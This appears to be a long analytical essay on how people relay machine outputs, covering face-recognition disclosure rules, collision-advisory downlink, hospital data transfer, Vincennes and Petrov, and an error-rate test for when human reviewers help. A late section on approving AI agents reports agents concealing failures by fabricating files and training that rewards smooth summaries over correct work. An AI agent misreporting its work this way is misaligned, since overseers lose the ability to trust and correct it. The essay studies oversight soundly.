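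Indiana adopted a similar rule on line-ups in 2025. The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* bars police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect from holding a line-up without other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. The line-up therefore cannot be the only support for the search, but the rule does not govern how an officer describes the search in a report.

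In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *State v. Miles* that prosecutors must disclose any use of face recognition in a criminal case and how it contributed to the prosecution. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) reports that the court declined to set a rigid checklist for disclosure. The ruling should make it harder to conceal a search with a phrase like "investigative means". But it protects people the state is already prosecuting, so the disclosure may come after an arrest. In Fargo, the police chief banned the use of West Fargo's face-recognition system and required supervisors to review such cases before they go to prosecutors.

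None of these rules covers gunshot alerts, and nobody has published a measurement of how the rules affect police reports or wrongful arrests. Dillon's lawyers list no wrongful arrest by Detroit police after February 2023. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because cases can take years to come to light. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman on their list, was arrested in June 2021 at the request of Maryland police, and her arrest became public only in April 2026.

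## Catching or avoiding a wrong report before anyone acts

The detective in the Robert Williams case received one face from a list of 243, so he could not have told the magistrate about the others. One remedy is to send the whole output to the person who will act on it. If someone still has to report the output, a clearer display can make misreading less likely, and checking the report against the display can catch a mistake before anyone acts on it.

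### Sending collision warnings to controllers

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and can issue an instruction, called a resolution advisory, to climb, descend or change vertical speed. The advisory typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before a possible collision. Pilots must follow it even if an air traffic controller tells them otherwise. In most places the controller's screen doesn't show the advisory, so the pilots have to report it by radio while flying the manoeuvre.

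A controller who has not heard about a collision-avoidance advisory may give the crew the opposite instruction. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told an airliner's crew to descend while the aircraft's own system was instructing them to climb. They descended and hit another aircraft, and 71 people died. German investigators recommended work on "downlink", which automatically sends the advisory to the controller's screen.

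EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation agency, has studied how well pilots report collision avoidance advisories. Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud examined 180 incidents for the agency in *PASS Final report* (2010). EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Resolution Advisory (RA) Downlink Workshop Report* (2009) describes a meeting in Berlin where researchers presented other figures.

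| Source | Advisories counted | Share that pilots reported |
|---|---|---|
| Aveneau and colleagues | Incidents in which one aircraft received an advisory | 94% |
| Aveneau and colleagues | Incidents in which both aircraft received one | 79% |
| EUROCONTROL workshop | "Climb" or "descend" | About 50% |
| EUROCONTROL workshop | All other types | About 20% |

Aveneau and colleagues warn that their own rates are probably too high because they concentrated on incidents already reported. The workshop's rates may make pilots look worse than they are, because international rules require a report only when the advisory takes the aircraft off its clearance, and crews often stayed silent when the other aircraft's crew had already spoken. Even so, missing half of the "climb" and "descend" advisories is serious because these are the most likely to change an aircraft's path.

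Many of the reports also come late. SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025), an article on an aviation safety website, states that pilots report 50% of all advisories within 16 seconds. Pilots report too few advisories for that to be possible, so the figure presumably means half of the reports they make. EUROCONTROL's *Study of Latency of RA Downlink* (2007) modelled how controllers learn of advisories, both from pilots' reports and by noticing an unexpected change of altitude themselves. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS RA Downlink Safety Summary Report* (2007), which drew on this model, controllers might never learn of up to 15% of advisories and would learn of the rest after 30 seconds on average. Most advisories last between 5 and 45 seconds, so the manoeuvre may be nearly over by then.

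It is harder to say how often the reports are wrong. Aveneau and colleagues found that what pilots said did not always match the advisory they received. In one of the 37 cases where only one aircraft received an advisory, the pilot reported only a "traffic advisory", a milder alert that another aircraft is nearby. That is a relay error, but one case is too few to give a reliable rate.

### What downlink changed

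Downlink would be much faster than voice. In the model, the average delay with existing radar was 8 seconds, and 95% of advisories reached the controller's attention within 11.5 seconds. EUROCONTROL's *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study)* (2007), the final report of the same project, gives 9 seconds instead of 11.5. That difference is small compared with the 30 seconds that voice takes.

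There is much less evidence that this speed prevents dangerous instructions. In a simulation with 12 controllers, EUROCONTROL counted only two contradictory instructions in 48 runs. Both came in runs without downlink, but if half the runs had downlink, chance would produce that result one time in four. The controllers seemed to understand the encounter better with downlink, though it may have drawn their attention away from other aircraft.

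The model suggested that downlink could prevent 80–90% of cases where a controller unknowingly intervenes in a high-risk encounter. But EUROCONTROL's safety assessment found only a marginal improvement in the outcome, partly because pilots are supposed to ignore the controller anyway. Relying on pilots to do so may be too optimistic. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's going on up there?* used radar data from nine million flight hours and classed only 38% of advisories as "followed". Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still did not fly almost a third of advisories correctly.

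SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) describes later simulations in Langen, Germany. It reports that downlink was feasible but that its contribution to safety remained unclear, because the simulations could not reproduce authentic advisories.

The automatic messages also had faults. Louyot (2009) collected more than 350,000 of them from six radars for *Analysis of RA Downlink data* and found that 96% were empty. A few dozen aircraft with faulty transponders had sent most of the empty messages, which software can easily filter out. Other faults are harder to spot. When the other aircraft had an older type of transponder, about a third of the messages gave the wrong position for it. Of 880 encounters, 7% involved a "ghost" aircraft, such as a simulated one in a test flight or one that the system had created by tracking itself.

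### Why people objected to downlink

In an earlier EUROCONTROL experiment, most of the 30 controllers saw clear benefits in downlink. The objections were mainly about who would be responsible for what. According to SKYbrary, controllers must keep giving instructions until a pilot reports an advisory. If the advisory appears on the controller's screen first, the controller must either speak and risk contradicting it or stay silent while still formally responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. The pilots do not know whether the controller can see the advisory.

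Some controllers in the simulations feared being blamed if they saw an advisory, the pilot ignored it, and they did nothing. This fear is reasonable, because someone who never received the information can't be accused of failing to act on it.

Another problem is that the downlink shows the advisory the pilot received, which the pilot may not be following. A controller who sees "climb" and moves other traffic out of the way could make things worse if the aircraft descends. The advisory may also have reversed during the few seconds it took to reach the screen. At the EUROCONTROL workshop, the American regulator said it had no plans to show advisories to controllers, partly because pilots who did not comply could cause confusion.

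Many advisories would also be a distraction. In Louyot's data, 61% of the advisories in unintentional encounters only required pilots to adjust their vertical speed, which they can often do without departing from the controller's instructions. The software would show every advisory because it cannot identify the ones that require a departure.

Several air traffic services adopted downlink anyway, but the UK regulator asked its national service not to use it. Equipment costs were not the main obstacle. EUROCONTROL expected radar costs to be negligible because the messages were already part of the standard, although control centres would have to modify their own systems.

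EUROCONTROL's design also kept the pilots' voice reports. This is sensible because a pilot can say "unable" or explain what the aircraft is doing. Downlink could prevent relay errors by the pilot, but the safety assessment warned that a controller who has just seen an advisory might expect the pilot to confirm it, and so mishear a report that differs from it (expectancy bias).

### Sending medical readings automatically

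The evidence that direct transfer reduces errors is stronger in hospitals. In Wood and Finkelstein's *Comparison of automated and manual vital sign collection at hospital wards*, six nurses each used the manual method with five patients and automatic transfer with another five. At least one error reached the electronic record in 30% of the manual cases and in none of the automatic ones. Readings took an average of 68 minutes to become available with the manual method and less than three with automatic transfer. The manual times varied enormously, so a few very late entries probably account for much of the 68-minute average. The nurses also preferred the automatic method.

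Each record contains several numbers, so the error rate per number was lower than 30%. If each record held five numbers and the errors were independent, an error rate of about 7% per number would put at least one error in 30% of records.

The automatic records contained no errors, but there may have been too few of them to rule out a substantial error rate. If each patient supplied one record, there were only 30, and a system with a true error rate of 10% would produce 30 error-free records about 4% of the time. *Data entry automation improves cost quality performance and job satisfaction* compared manual and automatic entries in a much larger sample, 1,933 consecutive records made by 49 nurses and nursing assistants on one ward. The error rate fell from about 20% with manual entry to zero with automatic entry. One comparison in an emergency department found no clear difference in correctness,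 but it may have been too small to detect one.

An automatic transfer copies the device's mistakes along with its correct readings. The blood pressure monitors that too often produced a diastolic reading of 62 would have sent the same number over a cable. If a nurse attaches the monitor to one patient while another's record is open, the system can file the reading under the wrong name. Typing a number gives the nurse a chance to notice that it looks absurd, though few nurses will catch every such error. A hospital that removes the typing should still ask someone to confirm the patient and look at the result.

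In *Measuring the rate of manual transcription error in outpatient point-of-care testing*, Mays and Mathias (2019) call electronic connections the safest way to move laboratory results, but note that organisational problems, technical barriers and limited resources often prevent clinics from connecting their devices.

The same principle works for text. A face-recognition examiner could attach the candidate list, the scores and the warning to the lead report, and the detective could attach all of it to the warrant request. The Boston clinic that sent doctors their patients' chatbot transcripts did something similar. The extra material takes time to read, and a magistrate may still mistake a 93% similarity score for a 93% chance of guilt. The output therefore needs a short explanation of the numbers, preferably written by someone who isn't seeking the warrant.

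### Putting the right information on the screen

On the Vincennes, direct transfer had in a sense already happened, because the airliner's altitude was available on the small read-outs at the consoles. Reviewers of the shooting advised the Navy to show altitude, and whether it was rising or falling, on the large screens in front of the captain.

An upward arrow beside the symbol would have shown the direction and spared the operator from comparing successive numbers, a step in which people can easily go wrong. Nobody could have mistaken the arrow for a range. In an experiment on displays for spacecraft operators, people noticed problems sooner and diagnosed them more accurately when the screen explicitly showed how readings were changing.

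People could also have noticed a large arrow without looking for it. Golf Whiskey might have ignored it, as he ignored his read-out, but anyone else in front of the four large screens could have seen it and objected.

The Navy's longer-term response was a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. According to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, it began because of the Vincennes incident and an earlier one in 1987, when an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles. Stark had made the opposite mistake from Vincennes by not defending itself against a real attack, so a display that only made crews slower to fire would have helped Vincennes but harmed Stark.

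The programme's researchers first studied the errors that officers typically made, then built a decision aid to address them. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) presented the aid in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. Its six parts gathered the data needed for particular decisions, set out possible explanations of an aircraft's behaviour, and helped officers judge how plausible each explanation was and compare them. They also reminded officers of required responses and linked alerts more clearly to positions on the map.

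Listing alternative explanations on the screen goes further than adding an altitude arrow because it addresses scenario fixation as well as misreading. On the Vincennes, a screen that listed both "airliner" and "F-14" would have had to show the steady climb, the civilian transponder code and the position inside an airway as evidence for an airliner. An officer could still have rejected that explanation, but it would have been harder to forget.

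The aid could also mislead its users. It would have received the stray military code from the identification supervisor's instrument, and might have listed that code as strong evidence for an F-14. A summary that rates an aircraft as a probable threat also hides the readings behind the rating, so an officer who trusts it has less reason to check them. This over-reliance is called automation bias, and a persuasive layout could make it worse. The altitude arrow is cruder, but it shows a reading and lets the crew interpret it.

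To show that such an aid prevents relay errors in a simulator, researchers would need to compare each spoken report with the speaker's screen, as the Vincennes inquiry did with its tapes. Checking only the crew's decisions could miss errors, because a crew might decide correctly even after someone misreported a number that did not affect the decision.

Crews also need training to use new displays. Rogers rarely used the read-out he already had, so a new screen would have helped him little without a change of habit. Seven years into TADMUS, Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* set out plans to study the decision aid and team training together. Smaller budgets and crews had meanwhile pushed more training onto the ships, and McCarthy and colleagues describe a self-paced trainer for shipboard use.

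Every addition also takes up space and attention. EUROCONTROL's experts worried that controllers could confuse the downlink symbol for "climb" with the one for "maintain vertical speed", and that downlink labels would cover other information. In the simulations, controllers using downlink were slightly more likely to be late handing aircraft over to colleagues after an advisory. The researchers saw no increase in aircraft coming too close together afterwards, so any loss of attention was probably small.

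### Read-back and standard phrases

When people have to speak, the most familiar check is read-back, in which the listener repeats the message and the speaker listens for mistakes. Pilots do this with controllers' instructions every day. Read-back needs no extra equipment, but it takes time on a channel that others may need, and it works only if the speaker pays attention to the reply.

Read-back checks what the listener heard against what the speaker said, but not against the display. Suppose the speaker misreads the screen in ten messages and the listener mishears ten other messages. Perfect read-back would catch all ten mishearings but none of the misreadings, because the speaker would hear the misread number repeated and confirm it. A colleague who compared the listener's version with the screen and noticed 90% of discrepancies would catch 18 of the 20 errors.

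If Golf Whiskey had read "descending" back to the tactical information coordinator, the coordinator would presumably have confirmed it. Read-back would have failed in the Díaz case too, because Hooper and England each attached his own meaning to "check complete". Hooper could have repeated the phrase word for word and England would have heard nothing wrong. A listener who restates the decision in full gives the speaker much more to check. If Hooper had replied "confirming no goal, offside", England would probably have corrected him before play restarted.

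Standard phrases help when they state the actual information. FlightGlobal's summary of EUROCONTROL incident data identifies non-standard wording as the main failing in operational communications, and lists misunderstanding and language or accent problems among the main failings in spoken ones. But "check complete" was also standard wording, and "Onside, award the goal" would have been just as short and much harder to misinterpret.

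New wording takes a long time to reach everyone. The standard phrases for reporting collision advisories changed in November 2007, and Aveneau and colleagues found that some pilots used the version that was not in force at the time. An analyst told the EUROCONTROL workshop that a significant number of airlines still had outdated manuals, and that reporting had not changed noticeably when the rules did. During a changeover, two people can each follow their own manual and still misunderstand each other.

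### Naming the source and looking again

A speaker can also say where a claim comes from. "My read-out shows 12,000 and rising" is a direct report of a reading, but a speaker who says "Net 15 says it's descending" makes clear that they haven't seen one. If Golf Whiskey had attributed the claim this way, Rogers would have known that his adviser was repeating someone else. Listeners can also ask, "Did you see that yourself?"

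Naming the source of a report takes a few seconds and makes false corroboration easier to spot, because three people who name the same source are giving one report. But it depends on people knowing their source, and the experiments on phantom memory suggest that they can be sincerely mistaken. The accidents are good reasons to adopt the habit, but we can't tell from them how many errors it would prevent.

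The stronger check is to have a second person read the display, ideally before hearing the first person's version, which could create the kind of expectation that misled students in the life-support experiment. The colleague who reviewed the Robert Williams match could not make this check without the candidate lists.

The experiments with pairs of students showed that adding a person doesn't guarantee a second check. The second person needs a specific task, such as reading out the altitude and whether it is rising or falling, and enough time to do it. Having someone stand by for every message takes a lot of staff time, so a second check makes most sense just before an irreversible action.

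The check also has to be able to stop the action. The replay operator in the Díaz case and Lieutenant Colonel Petit's staff in Kandahar both reached the right answer, but it did not reach the person about to act soon enough. A short compulsory pause before restarting play in the first case, and a direct line to the ground force commander in Uruzgan in the second, would have made their checks much more useful.

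### Comparing words with machine data

Software can make some of these comparisons while people are still talking or typing. In the simplest case, a hospital nurse copies a number from a monitor into a tablet. If the two devices are connected, the tablet can flag an entry of 120 when the monitor shows 126. A hospital with that connection could usually send the reading directly instead, but the comparison is useful where staff may have a good reason to enter a different number, such as one from a repeat measurement by hand.

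Spoken reports are harder to check, because the software must recognise the words and match them to the right reading. On the Vincennes, it would have had to determine whether "ten" meant 10,000 feet or ten miles, which the coordinator probably confused. It would also have had to identify the aircraft he meant. If a speaker had used the airliner's old track number, the software might have checked the report against a different aircraft and wrongly confirmed that the airliner was descending.

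False alarms would decide whether anyone kept listening to such a system. Suppose people make 10,000 spoken reports and 20 are wrong. Software that catches 90% of the errors will flag 18 of them. If it also flags 1% of the correct reports, it will raise about 100 false alarms, and only 15% of its warnings will be real:

18 / (18 + 100) = 15%

If a system flags only 0.1% of the correct reports, it will raise about ten false alarms, and 64% of its warnings will be real. A developer could truthfully say the first system has a false-alarm rate of 1%, although 85% of its warnings would be false. A buyer should ask for both the false-alarm rate and the share of warnings that are false, and how noisy the test recordings were.

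Controllers who receive both downlink and voice reports can already make this kind of comparison, but they have to notice a mismatch themselves. EUROCONTROL's assessment proposed that false advisories should appear no more than once in 100,000 operating hours, though it called this figure very provisional. It also recommended working out in advance what controllers should do when the pilot and the screen disagree. A busy controller can't investigate which is correct, and both may be right if the pilot is truthfully describing a manoeuvre that the machine did not order.

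When a spoken report doesn't match the display, the safest response is usually to look at the reading again and ask the speaker to repeat the report. Automatically replacing the person's words with the machine's number would present every sensor fault as fact. The lack of a warning from the software should not count as confirmation either. On the Vincennes, software could have checked "F-14" against the label on the ship's screens and found a match, because the crew had typed the label themselves.

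## When a person between output and action lowers or raises error

Read-back and second readers make a relay more reliable, but some messages would be more accurate with no relay. A person who handles a machine's output can catch its mistakes but also add new ones. Which effect is larger depends partly on how often the machine is wrong.

### The error-rate test

Suppose a machine's outputs are wrong at rate e. The person's correcting rate, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that the person puts right. The corrupting rate, d, is the share of right outputs that the person turns into wrong reports. The final errors are the machine's errors that the person missed plus the errors that the person added:

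Final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d

Without the person the rate would be e, so the person helps only if:

ec > (1 − e)d

Suppose a person corrects 60% of wrong outputs and corrupts 2% of right ones. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the final error rate is 2% + 1.9% = 3.9%, so the person lowers error. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, the final error rate is 0.4% + 1.98% = 2.38%, more than twice the machine's own rate.

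| Machine's error rate | Final error rate with this person | Corrupting rate above which the person does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 2.38% | 0.61% |
| 0.1% | 2.04% | 0.06% |

This person stops helping once the machine's error rate falls below d/(c + d), or about 3.2%. Someone who lowered error with an old machine can therefore raise it with a more accurate one, even if they are no worse at the job.

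Rearranged, the condition becomes c/d > (1 − e)/e. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the person must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to corrupt a right one. If it is wrong 1% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. The person in the example is 30 times as likely, so they would lower error with the first machine and raise it with the second.

Hospital staff in Oxfordshire rounded about 2% of systolic blood pressures while copying them from a screen, so a corrupting rate of 2% is not especially pessimistic. Users in the Oxford chatbot trial left out correct suggestions far more often, although nobody had asked them to repeat what the chatbot said.

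Correction rates are harder to find. A figure like ShotSpotter's, for how often reviewers change the machine's output, is the sum of ec and (1 − e)d, and neither term can be worked out from the sum alone.

### When one error costs more than another

The test so far treats all errors as equally bad. To weigh them by cost, multiply each side by the average cost of the errors concerned:

ec × (cost of an error corrected) > (1 − e)d × (cost of an error added)

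A machine that is wrong 1% of the time makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs. The person in the example corrects six of them and adds about 20, so removing the person would result in fewer errors. But suppose each of the machine's errors would cause an attack on an innocent aircraft, while each of the person's only delays a decision. If an attack does 100 times as much harm as a delay, the person prevents 600 units of harm and causes 20. Keeping the person reduces total harm whenever a corrected error would have done more than about 3.3 times as much harm as an added one.

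The same person can also reduce the total number of errors. With a machine that is wrong 5% of the time, they correct 30 errors in 1,000 outputs and add 19. This does more good than harm unless the added errors are, on average, more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the corrected ones. In the Überlingen collision, where a controller contradicted a correct instruction from the aircraft's system, the added error was far more harmful than that.

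The errors people can add depend on what they can change. Someone who can only cancel an attack cannot start one by mistake, but can leave a ship undefended, as happened to USS Stark. The crew of USS Vincennes could make either error, and their false report made firing more likely.

If one kind of error is catastrophic, the person's net effect depends almost entirely on how often they cause or prevent that error. Such errors are usually too rare for anyone to measure that rate, so an estimate that looks precise would rest on a guess.

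### What average rates hide

A single value of c or d can hide large differences between cases. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors, five of them among 900 routine cases and 45 among 100 unusual ones. If the person in the example reviews everything, 39 errors remain. If the person reviews only the unusual cases, about 24 remain: the five routine errors, 18 that the person missed and one that the person added. Reviewing less leaves fewer errors because the routine cases contain few errors to correct and many correct outputs that the person could make wrong.

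This works only if someone can tell in advance which cases are unusual. It also assumes that the person is as good at unusual cases as at routine ones, which may well be false. A blurred picture that misleads the software will often mislead the person too. If the person corrected only 10% of the errors in the unusual cases, about 47 errors would remain, barely fewer than the 50 the machine makes alone.

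Seeing the machine's answer first can lower the rate at which reviewers correct its errors (c), because of automation bias. This rate tends to rise together with the rate at which they reject correct outputs (d), since a suspicious reviewer does more of both. A manager who tells staff to be more sceptical may therefore improve c but worsen d.

### Petrov's false alarm

The best-known argument for keeping a person between output and action rests on what Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer on 26 September at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight his screens showed an American missile launch, then four more, with the information rated highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were very tense. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier,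 killing 269 people.

Petrov called his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and other operators told him they had detected no missiles. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite alarm.

This was an override. Petrov read the display correctly, and by calling the alarm false he told his superiors both that there had been an alarm and that he did not believe it. If he had told them the screens were clear, he would have been lying. If he had misread the screen and reported one missile instead of five, he would have made a relay error, even if the mistake had happened to calm everyone down.

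Petrov would also have reported accurately if he had forwarded the alarm without judging it. His superiors would have heard that the system had detected five missiles and rated the information as reliable. They would have had only minutes to assess it, without the judgement of Petrov, who was best placed to doubt it and probably knew more about the system's weaknesses than they did. That might not have led to war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no one person could have started or prevented one, because a nuclear launch required confirmation from several sources.

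The error-rate test supports Petrov if we apply it only to alarms. The system was presumably right almost all the time, because there was no attack and it showed none. But nuclear attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm is false, so e can be close to 100% for alarms while being tiny overall. Someone who dismissed real alarms as readily as false ones would therefore still reduce the number of errors, although simply counting errors gives a missed attack the same weight as a false alarm.

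We can't tell from one success how often Petrov would catch a false alarm, let alone how often other people would. He put his chances of being right at about even, and the case is well known because he was right. He also thought that his colleagues, career soldiers with a more strictly military education, would have reported an attack. If he was right about them, the outcome depended on who was on duty that night.

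### Carrying, judging and authorising

Petrov's case is a good reason to have people judge alarms, but a much weaker reason to have them carry data by voice. "Human in the loop", the usual phrase for human control of a machine, does not distinguish between these roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several traditions. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In debates about autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, people supply feedback that developers use to train the system.

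For the chain from output to action, it helps to separate three jobs:

- Carrying data means getting a reading to the next person unchanged.
- Judging it means deciding whether the reading is right and what it implies.
- Authorising action means deciding what to do and answering for it.

On the Vincennes, the tactical information coordinator was supposed to relay the aircraft's altitude. Golf Whiskey was supposed to assess it, but mostly passed on what he had heard. Rogers authorised the attack without an accurate altitude reading or an independent assessment of the reported one.

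Someone who only carries data has almost no chance to correct it, so c is close to zero. The final error rate is then e + (1 − e)d, which is higher than e if the person makes any mistakes. Adding a person to the chain can improve accuracy only if that person judges the output.

### How much to leave to the machine

A cautious organisation might keep people in all three jobs, because anyone who handles a reading may notice a mistake or add useful context, and there is a named person at every step. But each additional person can also corrupt the reading, and the people who judge it later may never find out.

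Automating only the transfer of the output avoids much of this, as the hospital studies of direct transfer showed, although the evidence that downlink prevents accidents is weak. People still judge the output and decide what to do, but they also have to look at it, and Golf Whiskey did not.

A third arrangement lets the machine act within set limits while a person can stop it. The argument for this is strongest when there is no time to ask a person first. A car that brakes automatically before a collision would be useless if the driver had to approve each stop. The arrangement is much riskier when a wrong action is quick and irreversible. On the Vincennes, only 38 seconds passed between the turn of the firing key and the missile's impact. In such cases, a person may not have a real chance to notice a mistake and intervene, so the limits have to provide most of the safety.

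Accountability is a good reason to keep a person authorising arrests and attacks, even if a machine would make slightly fewer mistakes. The laws of war require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A magistrate who signs an arrest warrant must be satisfied that the evidence justifies it. These duties fall on people. A suspect can demand that an officer explain a decision in court, and a court can punish a commander, but a machine can't be held to account in either way.

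The argument from responsibility fails if the person has no real control. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that someone can remain responsible for a decision while the system shapes their judgement by directing their attention and influencing their confidence. The air traffic controllers similarly feared blame for advisories they could do nothing about. If an officer has two seconds to approve a target, requiring the officer's signature mainly determines who is blamed for an error.

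These arguments favour automating the relaying of outputs wherever the connection works well, and keeping people to judge and authorise actions that could do serious, irreversible harm. For frequent actions that are easy to undo, it is reasonable to let the machine act if someone has measured its error rate. The difficult cases are actions that are both irreversible and urgent, such as a warship's defence against a missile, where either giving a person a few seconds to decide or letting the machine act without them may lead to deaths.

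### Approving the work of AI agents

AI agents make the choice more pressing because they carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, with little direct supervision. They often ask the user for permission along the way. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this arrangement gradually makes people worse at overseeing the agents.

An agent produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them. After approving many harmless requests, users stop paying close attention, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. Over time, people who delegate a task also get out of practice, and newcomers may never learn it well enough to spot an error. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over in the rare cases that need it.

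In the error-rate test, c, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects, falls during the shift. If a machine is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer corrupts 2% of its right outputs, the reviewer must correct more than 38% of its errors to lower the final error rate. If a reviewer corrects 60% of errors at the start of the shift but only 20% when tired, the final error rate rises to 5.9%, compared with 5% without a reviewer.

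Agents also make it harder for people to know what they are approving. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Agents can conceal failures, for instance by fabricating a file they could not find. A user who repeats the agent's false account has relayed the output correctly, even though the output is wrong.

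Mistaken approvals may also affect training, because developers often treat approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward smooth summaries instead of correct work, which makes later errors harder to see.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new measurement of how quickly reviewers deteriorate. Some of its evidence is users' self-reports, and much of the rest comes from older kinds of automation. Still, its account of inattention fits the experiments in which pilots and students followed false instructions they could have checked.

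Several of its remedies would raise c. Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's, so that they don't just adopt it. Developers could specify what an agent may do without asking, which saves people's attention for decisions that need it, and require explicit verification before a consequential step. This is similar to reviewing only the unusual cases.

Organisations could also plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether reviewers catch them. This measures c directly, but not d. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so a fair test must also include outputs known to be correct. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that slow them down.

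They also answer two objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is still running. This reply is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out adaptation.

The other objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated. The objection is stronger under the error-rate test than they allow, at least for routine work, because a reviewer has to be extremely selective to improve on a very accurate machine. But a low average error rate doesn't show how rare an agent's disastrous mistakes will be, and those mistakes are the main reason to keep someone watching.

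### What current rules cover

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns how overseers judge a system's outputs. The text published by the European Commission requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can detect anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, and interpret and override outputs. The article also covers authorisation, because overseers must be able to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. It does not require anyone to check how an overseer reports an output to somebody else. It addresses the risk of trusting a machine too much, but not the risk of misreporting a correct output.

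The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of face recognition. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. That could be a strong check if both see the full output, which the second reviewer in the Robert Williams case did not. But EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate. Wrongful arrests are among the worst results of a false match, so the exemption could remove the check where people most need it.

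These requirements start to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems in December 2027 and, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), to AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

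The AI Act excludes military systems. The most prominent recent statement on those systems is an understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

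The narrower commitment concerns authorisation, and it is unclear whether shooting down a single aircraft would count as a major operation. The broader one could cover all three jobs, but "involved" is a very weak requirement, which the Vincennes would have met with the dozens of people involved on board.

Voice of America (November 2026) reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Until they do, it is better evidence of a shared aim than of any change in how either military handles a machine's output.

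Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* puts the obligation on the machine instead. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the company released the draft on 14 September 2026 to limit how its in-house models behave. THE Journal (September 2026) reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

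This mostly concerns authorisation, since it protects a person's power to refuse or stop an action but does little to help them judge whether stopping is right. A model that always stops when ordered to will also stop when the order is mistaken, though an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than an action nobody can halt. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

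## What logs must record to show where a report went wrong

The error-rate test requires knowing how often staff correct a machine's wrong outputs and how often they misreport its right ones. Very few organisations have these figures. Many store the outputs, but far fewer store what each person saw and said. Without those records, an organisation can't count relay errors or trace a false report after an accident.

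Suppose an AI system correctly finds a possible bleed in a patient's brain scan, and a doctor then prescribes a blood thinner, which could make the bleed much worse. The hospital has kept only the AI's output and the prescription. The nurse who passed on the result may have had only an older scan on the screen, or may have seen the right result and misreported it. The doctor may have misheard the nurse, or may have heard a correct report and openly disagreed with it. These records would look the same in all four cases, but a better screen would help only in the first.

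### Five items on one clock

To tell these cases apart, a log has to hold five things:

1. The output, with the version and settings of the system that produced it.
2. What each person's screen showed, including which result they had selected and what was out of view.
3. What each person said or wrote, word for word.
4. What the decision-maker received, which can be less than the relay sent. In Uruzgan, "AirTIC" had become "TIC" by the time it reached the helicopter base.
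5. What people or machines then did.

Every entry also needs a time from the same clock. Flight 655 came about two miles closer to the Vincennes every 19 seconds. If a voice recorder's clock were 20 seconds off from the radar's, a correct report of the range would look wrong by about two miles. The Department of Defense inquiry had to estimate the times of some events and warned that its timeline might not be in exactly the right order.

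Here is how the log might look in the invented hospital case.

| Time | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | Output | Software version 3.2. Scan at 22:10: no bleed. Scan at 02:05: possible bleed, left side |
| 02:14:20 | Display | Nurse's screen: both results in view, 22:10 scan at the top |
| 02:14:50 | Words | Nurse, by phone: "Her new scan's back. No bleed." |
| 02:14:50 | Received | Doctor's phone: the same words, complete |
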